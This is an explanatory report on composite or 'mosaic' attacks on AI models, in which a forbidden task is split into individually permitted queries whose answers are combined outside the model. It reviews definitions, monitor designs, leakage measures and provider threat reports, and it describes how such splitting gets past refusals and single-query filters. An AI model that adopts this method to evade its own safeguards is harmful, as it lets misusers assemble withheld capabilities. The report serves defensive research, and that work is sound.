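# Defining and detecting composite attacks on AI models

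## What a composite attack is and why checking single queries misses it

A composite attack on an AI model is a set of queries whose answers are each acceptable alone but together give the attacker something the model's provider wants it to withhold. Researchers also call it a decomposition attack or a mosaic attack. For example, suppose a company runs an assistant that reports payroll totals to any manager but never an individual's pay. A manager asks for the annual total including a new employee and receives 4,120,000. He then asks for the total without her and receives 4,050,000. He subtracts to get her salary, 70,000, which appears in neither answer.

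Both totals are true, the company allows both, and a finance department needs such figures every month. A rule that blocks any text containing an individual salary would not block either answer. Two colleagues could also ask one question each, weeks apart, and combine the answers. The inference depends on nobody else's pay having changed between the two totals, which the answers don't show. If another employee had received a raise of unknown size, the difference would no longer be her salary. How much a set of answers reveals therefore depends partly on what the person holding them already knows.

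The payroll case involves a withheld fact. The cases that worry AI companies more often involve a withheld ability, such as producing working malware, and the answers are parts rather than numbers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes such attacks as "mosaic prompts", in which a user obtains permissible pieces in separate conversations and joins them outside the model. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, though according to the paper the model might supply that structure too. Each query, taken with its answer, is one fragment of the composite attack.

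### The guards around a model service

Providers protect a model in several layers. They train it on examples of requests it should refuse. They add filters, which are separate programs (often language models themselves) that read the user's input or the model's output and block what breaks the provider's policy. They also monitor accounts and ban users who violate the rules. The UK's AI Security Institute groups safeguards into those in the model, in the surrounding system, in access and in maintenance. It notes that all but the first become largely infeasible once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it. Detecting composite attacks is therefore mainly a task for services that keep the model on their own machines.

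These layers differ in how much text they use. A model trained to refuse uses at most the current session, meaning one conversation, and doesn't carry its contents into the next. Many filters use less. A stateless monitor judges only the current query, or the query and its answer, while a stateful monitor's decision also depends on earlier queries or answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes standard monitors as treating each conversation in isolation, so even a monitor with a memory of the whole session starts afresh when the user opens another.

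Account monitoring can examine more than a single query. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million accounts banned for violations of all kinds from July to December 2025. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and says it found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. Neither number shows how many of the banned users had split a forbidden task into queries that were each acceptable.

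A filter that checks single queries can miss a composite attack even if it never makes a mistake. The notation in *LLM Censorship* shows why. Let P be the set of texts that the provider permits. A filter is a function f that takes one text x and returns it unchanged if x is in P, and otherwise returns a permitted replacement, such as a refusal. Suppose f makes no errors. The two payroll totals, a and b, are both in P, so f(a) = a and f(b) = b, and the manager computes a − b himself. The company's rule applies to the pair, but f receives only one text at a time, so reducing a real filter's errors would not stop this attack.

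### Jailbreaks, escalation and other neighbours

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sorts most jailbreaks into three families. Some use languages or encodings that safety training barely covered, some use persuasion and role-play, and some use text that a search algorithm has optimised against the model. All three aim at a single forbidden answer, which appears in the output if the jailbreak succeeds, so a defender can look for it there. The survey therefore rates checking the output as a very strong baseline defence, provided that the provider can recognise harmful output, but a composite attack never produces such an output.

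Multi-turn escalation looks more like a composite attack, since it also takes several queries. In Crescendo, the best-known method of this kind, the attacker moves a conversation step by step towards the forbidden subject. The last answer is still forbidden, so a check of that answer alone could catch it. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mosaic attacks from escalation because their fragments need not become more harmful as the conversation goes on; the risk comes from their combination. The fragments may not even have an order; the manager, for example, could have asked for the smaller total first.

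A provider can therefore make real progress against jailbreaks without making composite attacks any harder. For this reason, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls robustness to adversarial prompts "fundamentally insufficient" for safety. The tests by Brown and colleagues are consistent with this claim, since composite attacks had the largest advantage over jailbreaks on the model that best resisted direct requests.

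Some security researchers use "composing attacks" to mean combining different types of attack on one model so that, for instance, an attack that alters inputs to cause errors helps another that infers properties of the training data. This report does not use "composite attack" in that sense.

### Dual use

The deeper difficulty is that honest users often need exactly what a fragment asks for. An accountant wants the payroll total, a student wants the chemistry explained, and a programmer wants the function that reads a file. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has beneficial and harmful applications, and the text of the request may be the same for both. A capability is one testable piece of knowledge or functionality that an answer supplies. A matched benign query is an ordinary user's query for the same capability that a fragment asks for.

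Suppose a stateless monitor lets the model answer a certain query with probability p. The monitor sees only the query, so p must be the same whoever sends it. If this query is the last fragment an attacker needs, the attack succeeds with probability p, and an honest user who sends the same query gets help with probability p. Setting p to zero stops the attacker but also denies help to the honest user. La Malfa and colleagues prove a version of this result: if such an "ambiguous fragment" exists, no stateless defender can guarantee that attacks never succeed and still provide any help in the honest context. This is a worst-case theorem, and it does not establish how many real queries are ambiguous in this strict sense.

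If 10,000 people send the same query in a month and one of them is an attacker, refusing the query is right once and wrong 9,999 times. A more accurate classifier of single queries does not improve this ratio, because the text is identical each time.

Small differences in wording or emphasis may help give an attacker away, because attackers and honest users seldom write identical text. Brown and colleagues tested this with Llama-Guard-3-8B, an openly available safety classifier. They took one set of questions that guarded models refuse and another that such models answer, had a language model break both into sub-questions, and measured how well the classifier told the two kinds of sub-question apart. They used AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one; random guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.60 on the sub-questions,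 compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After the researchers trained it on examples of the attacks, it scored 0.76 on the sub-questions and 0.89 on the jailbreaks.

So wording carries a weak signal, and the test of the trained classifier favoured the defender because the same model wrote both the training attacks and the test attacks. The harmless queries also came from a machine that split up exam-style questions, and real users may write quite differently. A larger classifier could well beat 0.76. But with one attacker among 10,000 users, almost everyone flagged by a detector of about that quality would be honest.

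*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests two other ways to handle dual-use requests. A provider could detect every request for a dual-use capability and then use a classifier to separate legitimate from malicious intent. If the classifier reads only the request, the same ambiguity remains. The provider could instead require authorisation, such as proof that the user is a certified security professional. The argument above doesn't apply to this approach, because authorisation adds information that the query lacks. According to the paper, such schemes were still hypothetical in 2024.

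A safeguard can also use earlier queries to judge a new one. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes that a stateless safeguard is enough in principle against direct requests, but that defending against composite attacks requires state. A record of earlier queries reduces the ambiguity but doesn't always remove it, since an auditor may have a good reason to ask for both payroll totals.

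### Misuse in providers' own reports

The clearest documented case comes from OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), which covers operations that the company found and banned. In one, a Russian-language operator used several ChatGPT accounts to seek tools for stealing credentials and for working inside computers already broken into. The model refused the direct requests. According to OpenAI, the operator then mostly used it to obtain "building-block code", which they "likely assembled into malicious workflows". CyberScoop, a security news site, quotes OpenAI describing the observed activity more generally as "otherwise innocuous requests" whose results the users probably put to malicious use elsewhere.

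The word "likely" is needed in that account because OpenAI saw the requests but only inferred the assembly, which took place on machines it could not inspect. Providers will usually be in this position, so anyone labeling such cases for a detector will face the same uncertainty. The operator had also first asked outright and been refused. Refused requests in an account's history are a warning sign, so an attacker who never makes one would probably be harder to find.

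A second case is less clear-cut. OpenAI's June 2025 report lists deceptive employment schemes among its ten cases, and Brown and colleagues analyse a scheme of this type, in which people used language models at each step of applying for remote jobs under false identities. They read it as a composite attack in which the forbidden task was getting the job by fraud and the fragments were cover letters and answers to interview questions. This reading fits the definition, but honest applicants also need cover letters, and the pattern alone does not show that anyone divided the task to avoid a refusal. Whether a definition should require such a purpose is an open question, because a provider can observe queries far more easily than purposes.

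Brown and colleagues also cite the January 2025 vehicle explosion in Las Vegas, whose perpetrator had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks law. This is a weak example of uplift, meaning the attacker's success rate with the guarded model minus the rate without it, because an ordinary web search would answer some of those questions.

Nobody outside the providers can say how common composite attacks are. Brown and colleagues call them common in practice. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) is rightly more cautious. Its experiments show that the attack can work, but estimating its prevalence would require private production logs that its researchers could not access. Threat reports cannot provide an estimate either, because companies select the cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, warns that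 its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI systems carried out or coordinated parts of the attack themselves, which suggests that a fragment may now just as easily be a task done by an AI agent as an answer to a question.

A single provider's logs may also hold only some of the fragments. In its October report, OpenAI noted a growing number of malicious users who appeared to use several AI models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) had already shown experimentally that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe by itself.

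In remarks reproduced by the trade publication Expert Insights, OpenAI says that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls in a grey zone where harm depends on context, and that it therefore concentrates on how malicious users behave over time instead of on isolated interactions. The remarks don't specify which patterns of behaviour count or how much of the judgement could be automated.

### Two research questions

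Defending against composite attacks requires a definition precise enough to decide whether a given set of queries and answers is one. It also requires a way for providers to detect these attacks automatically without turning away honest users who ask for the same things. Detection depends on the definition, because without one nobody can count the attacks a detector missed.

Research agendas have raised similar questions but not these two. Anwar and colleagues end their chapter on jailbreaks and prompt injection with eleven research questions that include neither. The closest is number 120, which is whether one can build secure systems around models that are not themselves robust, for example by filtering outputs. The chapter recognises the problem in one sentence, crediting the 2023 paper on mosaic prompts with the observation that "seemingly innocuous outputs might be composed to bypass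 constraints". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* asks how a provider could reliably detect "the request of dual-use system capabilities", but this concerns only single requests. Brown and colleagues addressed detection across a user's whole stream of queries in 2025, and La Malfa and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2026.

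## Writing a definition of a composite attack

A provider may want its model to refuse a task h. Completing h requires three pieces, A, B and C, and the model supplies each of them to anyone who asks. If someone asks for all three in separate sessions, whether this is a composite attack may depend on whether they combine the pieces, whether they meant to, and whether they could have completed h without the model. Researchers have defined composite attacks in terms of texts, whole conversations and the capabilities a person has collected, and these definitions treat such cases differently.

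### Permitted texts

Glukhov and colleagues define the attack in terms of texts. P is their set of permitted texts, and the rule for belonging to it may be syntactic, such as a list of banned words, or semantic, such as a ban on instructions for committing crimes. An attacker collects permitted texts e1, …, en and applies a structure S, the knowledge of how they fit together. The attack succeeds if the result, w = S({e1, …, en}), lies outside P. In the abstract task, the answers that supply A, B and C are all in P, and S turns them into w, a full solution to h. In the payroll case, S is subtraction.

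The definition places almost no limit on what S may contain. A useful model has to be able to print letters, so every forbidden text is a combination of permitted ones. A user who got the alphabet from a model would formally hold all the parts of every forbidden text. This is absurd as a description of risk, because someone who knows the order in which to put the letters already knows the text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest assessing practical risk case by case. That risk depends on how much of w comes from the answers and how much from S, which the definition does not measure.

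They also argue that a provider cannot always decide whether even a single text belongs to P. The argument concerns programs and rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. Suppose the provider permits some program behaviours and forbids others. A semantic filter then has to read the description of any program and decide whether its behaviour is permitted. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program, unless the provider permits all behaviours or none.

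No algorithm can check every program perfectly against even a simple rule, such as one that lets a program do anything except print the new employee's salary. For any program N, we can write a second program that runs N with its output switched off and then prints the salary. The second program breaks the rule exactly when N finishes. A perfect checker for the rule could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for all programs.

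The theorem applies to Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues note that it does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, or to models, which write texts of limited length. It also rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker that refused any program it failed to analyse would be safe but would turn away some harmless code. In practice, it is still hard to establish what a program will do when its author is trying to hide it, as malware detection has long shown. Composition is a separate problem, because it defeats even a filter that makes no errors.

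A further result in the same paper covers texts of limited length. The proof treats every reversible encoding of a forbidden text as forbidden too, if the recipient can decode it. It also relies on two assumptions, that the model can apply any encoding a user asks for and that the provider doesn't know which ones the user can decode. Any permitted text might then be a forbidden one in code, so P must either be empty or contain everything. The proof works only because the recipient could know any code, and by that standard even a weather forecast is a forbidden text. The result also covers only checks on outputs. Glukhov and colleagues say that it would not apply to "global" methods, which use a model's inputs and outputs together, although they expect these to remain vulnerable to composite attacks.

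They describe a service that could rule out composite attacks altogether. It would accept only a fixed list of inputs and give only a fixed list of outputs, so its provider could inspect every combination of answers in advance. They warn that this may take an unreasonable amount of work, since even thirty possible answers form more than a billion sets.

### Transcripts and the user's hidden purpose

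La Malfa and colleagues define harm over a whole interaction of N turns. At turn t, the user sends a prompt x_t and the defender returns a response y_t, which may be a refusal. The full transcript is τ = (x_1, y_1, …, x_N, y_N). Each interaction also has a type ω, which represents the user's real objective and is either malicious or benign. The user knows ω, but the defender does not.

Two functions, each equal to 0 or 1, describe harm. LocalBad_ω(x_t, y_t) is 1 if a single prompt x_t and its response y_t are harmful on their own. Fail_ω(τ), a harm predicate, is 1 if the transcript τ as a whole is harmful. A malicious type ω admits a mosaic if there is a transcript in which LocalBad_ω is 0 at every turn but Fail_ω(τ) is 1. For a benign type, Fail_ω(τ) is 0 for every transcript.

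Suppose a user whose objective is h asks for A, B and C over three turns. LocalBad_ω is 0 each time, because each piece is acceptable alone. Fail_ω is 1 if the defender answers all three prompts and 0 if it refuses any of them. The transcript with three answers is therefore a mosaic. Because the transcript includes refusals, the definition also shows where the defender could have prevented the harm. The transcript also records the order of the prompts, so Fail_ω can depend on order in tasks where it matters.

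Because the definition includes a hidden type, two identical transcripts can have different verdicts. Two people can type the same three prompts and receive the same three answers, and only one of them has carried out an attack. This agrees with how most people would judge the two users. But nobody can calculate Fail_ω from a provider's logs, since the logs don't contain ω. The definition is therefore a standard for judging a defender, and a monitor could not run it as a rule.

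La Malfa and colleagues apply this standard in the worst case, so a safe defender must never fail against any malicious type, however rare. They also mention a Bayesian version, in which the type follows a fixed probability distribution. That version is closer to the situation of a real provider, who has few attackers among many honest users, but the paper's main results do not use it.

Attackers who work together need no separate definition. La Malfa and colleagues prove that attackers who share an objective, see the same history and can coordinate are equivalent to one attacker who sends all their prompts. Two coworkers who each obtain one payroll total therefore count as a single attacker. However, the proof assumes that the defender has one joint record of everything the team asks. In a real service, the two coworkers' queries would arrive in separate logs, and somebody would first have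 to work out that they belong together.

The theory takes Fail_ω as given, so the experiments used a language model to judge each finished conversation instead. For two of the three models tested, the judge was a separate copy of the same model, which may share the blind spots of the model it assesses. The researchers also tested how many forbidden requests can be split at all. One model proposed a decomposition for each of about 40,000 harmful requests, and another judged that the pieces, joined together, preserved the original intent for 15,510 of them (38.8%). This figure depends on how well the first model splits requests and how the second judges the results, and a better splitter might raise it. But it suggests that many forbidden requests have no obvious decomposition.

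### Sets of capabilities

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* defines an attack by what the answers supply, regardless of how they are worded. It starts from a finite catalogue of protected tasks, where each task h has a set I_h of the capabilities needed to complete it. For a request q, Cap(q) is the set of capabilities that an ideal answer would provide. A ledger starts empty and gains Cap(q) whenever the service releases an answer to q, while a blocked request adds nothing. The attack on h succeeds when the ledger contains all of I_h.

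For the abstract task, I_h = {A, B, C}. The ledger grows from {A} to {A, B} to {A, B, C}, and the third answer completes the attack. The order makes no difference, and asking for A ten times adds it only once.

A task must meet three conditions to enter the catalogue. First, the service must refuse a direct request for it. Second, a fixed model that the attacker runs on his own computer must be unable to complete the task alone. Third, that model must be able to divide the task into two or more requests that a stateless classifier should allow, and whose answers are enough to complete the task together but not individually. The second condition deals with the alphabet problem by excluding any task that the attacker can complete from letters and his own knowledge.

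In the experiments, the attacker's model was a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that no longer refuses requests. The researchers put 491 synthetic programming tasks through this procedure, and 262 qualified. The service refused all 491 direct requests, and the attacker's model produced a properly formed plan for every task. The other 229 did not qualify because the pieces, or the program assembled from them, did not work when run, so a convincing decomposition is often not an attack by this definition.

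The ledger credits the attacker with an ideal answer even if the model's real answer contains a mistake. The paper calls this abstract success. It separately reports realised success, which requires every answer to pass its tests and the assembled program to work. Abstract success is better for evaluating a monitor, because a monitor should get no credit when an attack fails only because the model wrote faulty code. Realised success is closer to the harm an attack would do.

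*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), which proposes a detector, also takes the union of what a user has obtained. It looks for capabilities in the model's outputs, whereas Cap(q) depends only on the request. It also counts partial success. It scores its experimental attacks with a checklist of equally weighted items and a 50% threshold, and describes both choices as conventions. Under that threshold, someone who holds A and B but not C has succeeded at h. This is reasonable if A and B save the attacker most of the work, but less reasonable if the pieces are useless apart. For example, one payroll total is half of what the manager needs, but it reveals almost nothing about the salary.

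A plain ledger can also miss an indirect route. Suppose anyone who has D can work out B. An attacker who obtains A, C and D can then complete h, although B never appears in the ledger. Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives definitions that can handle this. They were written for AI systems built from several components, but they also apply to collections of answers. They use rules of the form "whoever has all of these capabilities also gets those". The closure of a set is the set plus everything added by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. In the example, one rule is that D yields B, and the other is that A, B and C together yield h. The closure of {A, C, D} therefore includes B and, because of B, also h.

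*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) restates these definitions for readers who know Datalog, a language for querying databases. If the list of capabilities is finite, applying the rules always ends, because each step must add another capability from the list. A computer can therefore always decide whether a set is safe once somebody has written the rules.

The sets {A, B} and {C} are each safe, but their union isn't. *Safety is Non-Compositional* attributes this to h needing A, B and C together, and concludes that improving the checks on individual components cannot remove the problem. A diagram that only links capabilities in pairs cannot express such a requirement without adding artificial points. The smallest example has three capabilities, two harmless and one forbidden, as in the payroll case, where the two totals are harmless and the salary is forbidden.

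### Whether another answer can reduce harm

With capability sets, an additional answer never makes a user less dangerous, because every subset of a safe set is safe, and so any set that contains an unsafe set is unsafe. Under the transcript definition, an additional answer can make a user less dangerous. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the manager that another employee's pay also changed between the two totals. This third answer gives him less reason to trust the difference.

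If harm can only grow as a user collects more fragments, a monitor can test the whole collection at once. If added fragments can also reduce harm, the whole collection may look harmless although some part of it is harmful, and an attacker may be able to discard the rest. La Malfa and colleagues show that a monitor with no further information about the harm predicate may then have to test every subset, which means about a million tests for 20 stored fragments.

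Assuming that harm only grows seems reasonable for code, because an attacker can run each piece and discard those that fail. The assumption is less accurate for facts the attacker cannot check. Any error there is on the side of caution, because the assumption can only overstate what the attacker knows.

### Cases on which the definitions disagree

The table applies each definition to four variants of the abstract task. The ledger column uses I_h = {A, B, C} without closure rules.

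| Case | Permitted texts | Transcripts | Capability ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker obtains A, B and C and combines them | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| An attacker obtains A, B and C but never combines them | No attack | Attack | Attack |
| A student obtains A, B and C and never combines them | No attack | No attack | Attack |
| An attacker obtains A and B from the model and C from a textbook, and combines them | Attack | Depends on how Fail is written | No attack |

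The student might have asked for A in one course, B in another and C out of curiosity. This is not an attack under the first definition, because nobody produces a forbidden text. Fail_ω is 0 because the student's type is benign. But the ledger is full, so by that measure the student has succeeded at h as completely as any attacker.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* assumes that ordinary users may ask for any of the capabilities but never collect a complete set. This makes it easy to separate ordinary users from attackers in an experiment, but a provider can't rely on it. If the set is small and the pieces are common, many honest people will complete it, like an auditor who asks for both payroll totals. A test that follows the assumption includes no such people, so it can't show how often a detector would flag them.

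Isak and Dressman deliberately separate capability from intent because, they argue, intent is a property of the prompt and users can present any request as innocent, whereas the model's output is harder to disguise. They would still record intent, but as a separate signal that each organisation can weigh for itself. This is a good argument against trusting the purposes that users state, but it does not apply to ω, the user's actual objective. No monitor will observe ω, but a researcher who builds a test set knows which simulated users are attackers and can label them. It therefore makes sense for the detector to track capabilities and for researchers to score its mistakes using the hidden type, so that the student counts as a false positive.

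In the textbook case, the attacker already has C before he asks the model anything. The definition over texts can include C in S, but the ledger leaves it out because the model never supplied it. One could solve this by adding to the closure definition a set K of everything the attacker already knows or can easily find. The model has then made h possible if h is in the closure of K and the ledger together, but not in the closure of K alone. With K = {C}, the answers A and B complete an attack. If K already contains all three pieces, the model has added nothing, even if it supplied all three.

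Deciding what belongs in K is hard. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, the catalogue's second condition serves the same purpose as K, but it tests only what one model can do within a fixed budget. It doesn't account for web searches, textbooks or helpful colleagues. A task can therefore qualify even if all its pieces can be found by searching the web, as some of the answers in the Las Vegas case could. The baseline also changes over time. A task beyond the attacker's own model this year may be easy for a free model next year, at which point it should leave the catalogue.

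Finally, the definition must specify whose ledger it is. Suppose three accounts ask for A, B and C respectively. They may all belong to one person, or to three strangers who never meet. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* uses these two cases to show that the provider's records can be identical in both. The ledger therefore belongs to the access coalition, meaning the person or people who can pool the answers, whether or not the provider can see the connection. Under this definition, the first case is an attack and the second is not, even when the provider cannot tell them apart.

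### Who decides what counts as harm

Every version of the definition requires someone to supply the harm predicate. The provider chooses P, the theory of transcripts takes Fail_ω as given, and experts or researchers write the catalogue of tasks.

A more basic objection is that "harmful" has no computable definition. Whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it, what they do with it and whose standards apply, and users, developers and regulators may disagree about all three. A theorist can write a symbol for "this answer is acceptable in this context" and prove theorems about it, as cryptographers do with their own security conditions, but nobody can write a program that calculates its value. Such a program would be a perfect filter. The objection goes further than Rice's theorem, which concerns exactly specified behaviours that no algorithm can always recognise, because harm has no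 exact specification.

A fixed catalogue avoids this problem. Checking whether a ledger contains I_h only requires comparing two lists. People still have to judge what is harmful, but they do so in advance, when they choose the tasks, and others can examine their choices. Isak and Dressman compare this with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of computer attack techniques that security teams consult when writing detection rules. A catalogue also makes an alarm easier to understand, because the alarm can show that a user holds, for example, two of the three components of a listed attack.

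Isak and Dressman acknowledge that a catalogue written by experts covers only attacks that somebody has decomposed in advance. They liken it to signature-based detection, which recognises known threats and tends to miss new ones. A detector that caught every attack in the catalogue and none outside it would get a perfect score on a test based on the same catalogue. The catalogue can also miss a new route to a listed task, unless the closure rules include it. Publishing more detail would help reviewers find such gaps, but a precise list of the pieces needed for a dangerous task would also help attackers.

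The size of the pieces also matters. If a catalogue lists "can read a file" as a capability, nearly every programmer who uses the service will have it, so recording it in the ledger will do little to distinguish one user from another. But if the catalogue lists only large, specialised components, an attacker who assembles one of them from smaller answers may never trigger an entry. Isak and Dressman expect the choice of breakdown to affect detection strongly, but their paper covers only two kinds of harm, too few to show how experts should make that choice.

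Even with a good catalogue, a detector still has to recognise the entries in ordinary language. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* tested this by asking Qwen3.5-35B-A3B whether a small set of requests completed a task. The model's AUC was 0.758 on 120 scenarios. Catching every complete set meant wrongly flagging 48.3% of the incomplete ones. A stronger model might do considerably better, but a definition that reduces harm to comparing lists still depends on an error-prone reading of text to fill them.

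Capability sets also work poorly for withheld facts. If the manager learns only that the new employee earns between 65,000 and 75,000, he has part of the secret, but a capability set records each item only as present or absent, so it can't represent this partial knowledge well. One can instead define harm by how much the answers change his beliefs about the salary.

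## Measuring how much a set of answers reveals

Suppose the manager initially considers eight salaries equally likely for the new employee, from 50,000 to 120,000 in steps of 10,000. His prior probability for her true salary, 70,000, is 1/8. If he learns that she earns less than 90,000, four salaries remain, and his posterior probability (his belief after the answer) is 1/4. Learning both payroll totals raises it to 1.

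Bayes' rule gives a posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each salary by the probability of receiving this answer if that were the true salary, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. It also covers unreliable answers, which shift probability from some salaries to others without ruling any out.

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of beliefs is. It is the sum of −p log p over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Learning that she earns less than 90,000 narrows eight equally likely salaries to four, which lowers the entropy by one bit, from 3 to 2.

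Mutual information is the average amount of entropy that an answer removes. For a secret S and an answer Y, it is

I(S; Y) = Σ_y p(y) Σ_s p(s|y) log[p(s|y)/p(s)],

where p(s) is the prior probability that the secret has the value s and p(s|y) is the posterior after the answer y. It is zero exactly when the answer and the secret are independent. Because it averages over all the answers a model might give, it describes a way of answering and not one particular answer.

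### Leakage about a forbidden answer

Mutual information counts all knowledge alike, including knowledge that the provider has no reason to withhold. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues therefore count only what an attacker learns about forbidden answers. Take a malicious question with one correct answer, which the provider wants to withhold. Let p(before) be the attacker's belief in that answer before he queries the model and p(after) his belief afterwards. The impermissible information leakage, or IIL, is

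IIL = p(after) × log[p(after)/p(before)].

Multiplying the logarithm by the attacker's final belief gives more weight to increases that leave the attacker confident. A rise in belief from 0.1 to 0.9 and one from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so the logarithm is 2.20 nats for each. The first leaves the attacker fairly sure of the answer, while the second leaves them with almost no idea. The IIL is 1.98 nats for the first and 0.02 for the second.

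This weighting suits an attacker who must act on a single answer better than one who can test many guesses. If the secret is a password, raising the attacker's chance of guessing it from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 111 cuts the search by a factor of nine, yet the IIL is only 0.02.

Glukhov and colleagues define the attacker's score as a number that is never negative, but IIL can be negative. If the attacker's belief in the forbidden answer falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the IIL is 0.1 × log 0.2, or −0.16 nats. For a prior p, the lowest possible IIL is −p/e, reached when belief falls to p/e (about 37% of p). If belief falls further, the IIL rises, reaching zero when the attacker rules the answer out. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the model's answers left the attacker's belief unchanged or that they thoroughly misled him.

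Negative scores can cancel positive ones when researchers average over many questions. Suppose an attacker's belief in the right answer rises from 0.5 to 0.64 on one question and falls from 0.5 to 0.1 on another. The two scores are 0.16 and −0.16, so the average is zero even though the attacker made progress on the first question. Researchers who report an average IIL should also report the share of questions on which belief rose.

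Glukhov and colleagues prove that IIL, averaged over all the answers a model might give to one attacker, cannot be negative, provided the attacker has correct expectations about how the model answers. If he wrongly trusts a model that often errs, his belief in the truth may fall on average. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) handles such cases with two probability distributions, one for what the attacker believes and another as the baseline. IIL uses only the attacker's beliefs, so it can't distinguish learning from being misled.

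In 2024, the researchers used IIL to compare composite attacks with jailbreaks on questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A small language model served as the attacker, and the probabilities it gave to the options were taken as its beliefs. With the more successful of two attacking models, composite attacks had a mean IIL of 0.95 nats on 35 biology questions, compared with 0.43 for jailbreaks. On 64 chemistry questions, the means were 0.48 and 0.32. For example, an attacker whose belief in the right option rises from 0.25 to 0.81 has an IIL of 0.95.

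The chemistry difference for that attacker could easily be chance (p = 0.32), but the other three comparisons, including both with the second attacker, were statistically significant. In the 2025 version, Glukhov and colleagues used 744 questions and four guarded models, and composite attacks again did better. They point out that experts did not consider the test's questions explicitly dangerous. The models are also old now, so the experiment is better evidence that one can measure IIL than that any current service leaks.

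### A limit for many answers

To set a limit in advance, a provider has to consider every answer that the model might give. Let A be the set of forbidden answers and h one possible record of k queries with their answers. The expected leakage is

I_A = Σ_h p(h) Σ_{a in A} p(a|h) log[p(a|h)/p(a)].

This is the formula for mutual information, except that the inner sum covers only the forbidden answers. Glukhov and colleagues say that a defence satisfies (k, ε)-information censorship if the expected leakage is at most ε for every set of k queries and every prior held by an attacker in a chosen family.

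Nobody can check this directly for a real service. Even with only 1,000 possible queries, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten. Glukhov and colleagues therefore start from a limit on single answers and derive a limit for k of them, which is a composition bound. If each answer has an expected leakage of at most ε, their theorem limits the total to

kε + D.

D is a sum with one term for each answer after the first. Each term measures how much that answer still depends on the earlier ones once the secret is fixed.

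An example with two bits shows why D matters. S is a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and R is a random bit set by a coin toss. One answer gives R. The other gives the exclusive-or of S and R, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Neither answer alone reveals anything about S, because R is independent of S and the exclusive-or is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever S is. But the exclusive-or of the two answers is S. If both values of S are forbidden knowledge, each answer alone leaks 0 nats and the pair leaks 0.69 nats, which is all the information in S. Here kε is 0 and D is 0.69, so the bound is exact.

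The payroll case has nearly the same structure. The combined pay of everyone else corresponds to R, and as long as the manager doesn't know it, he can learn almost nothing about the new salary from a single total.

Glukhov and colleagues remark that D vanishes if the answers are deterministic or independent once the secret is fixed. Deterministic here means that the secret alone fixes every answer. A model that always gives the same reply to the same query could still reveal both R and the exclusive-or, and D would still be 0.69 because the replies depend on R as well as on S. Turning off a model's randomness therefore does not guarantee that the leakage from separate answers can simply be added. The paper suggests that the secret alone could fix every answer when all answers derive from a single true value, but the payroll totals also depend on what everyone else earns.

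Even when D is zero, the total can exceed kε. Suppose the manager gives 60,000 and 80,000 a probability of 0.45 each and 70,000 a probability of 0.1, and only 70,000 is a forbidden answer. One query asks whether the salary is at least 70,000, and another asks whether it is at most 70,000. The salary alone determines both replies, so D is 0. Each reply has an expected leakage of 0.06 nats, so kε is 0.12 nats, but the expected leakage of the pair is 0.23 nats.

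The last step of the proof in the 2024 preprint wrongly replaces a sum over the forbidden answers with a sum over all answers. The full sum is a mutual information and cannot be negative, but the restricted sum can. The same problem appears with the split bit if only the value 1 is forbidden and has a prior of 0.1. The true leakage is then 0.23 nats, but the stated limit is about 0.07.

The theorem does hold for ordinary mutual information, which counts every answer. Leakage about forbidden answers never exceeds mutual information, so a provider could bound the total leakage by limiting the mutual information of each reply, but the bound would be loose. In the example with three salaries, each reply carries 0.69 nats of mutual information, so the bound for a pair is 1.38 nats, while the pair leaks 0.23 nats.

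### Keeping track of what an observer already knows

A defence that remembers its earlier answers can account directly for the dependence between answers. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies this idea to text generated from private data. The mechanism tracks what an observer would believe after everything released so far, and it adds noise to keep each new release within its own budget of mutual information. By an earlier theorem that the paper uses, the total leakage is at most the sum of these budgets, even if the observer chooses each request after seeing the previous replies. In the split-bit case, such a mechanism would release R without noise. The second answer would then reveal 0.69 nats, so the mechanism would have to blur or withhold it if less than that remained in the budget.

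This guarantee requires a known prior over the possible secrets and a complete record of what the observer has received. If two coworkers each obtain one half and the provider calculates leakage separately for each of them, it will find no leakage in either case.

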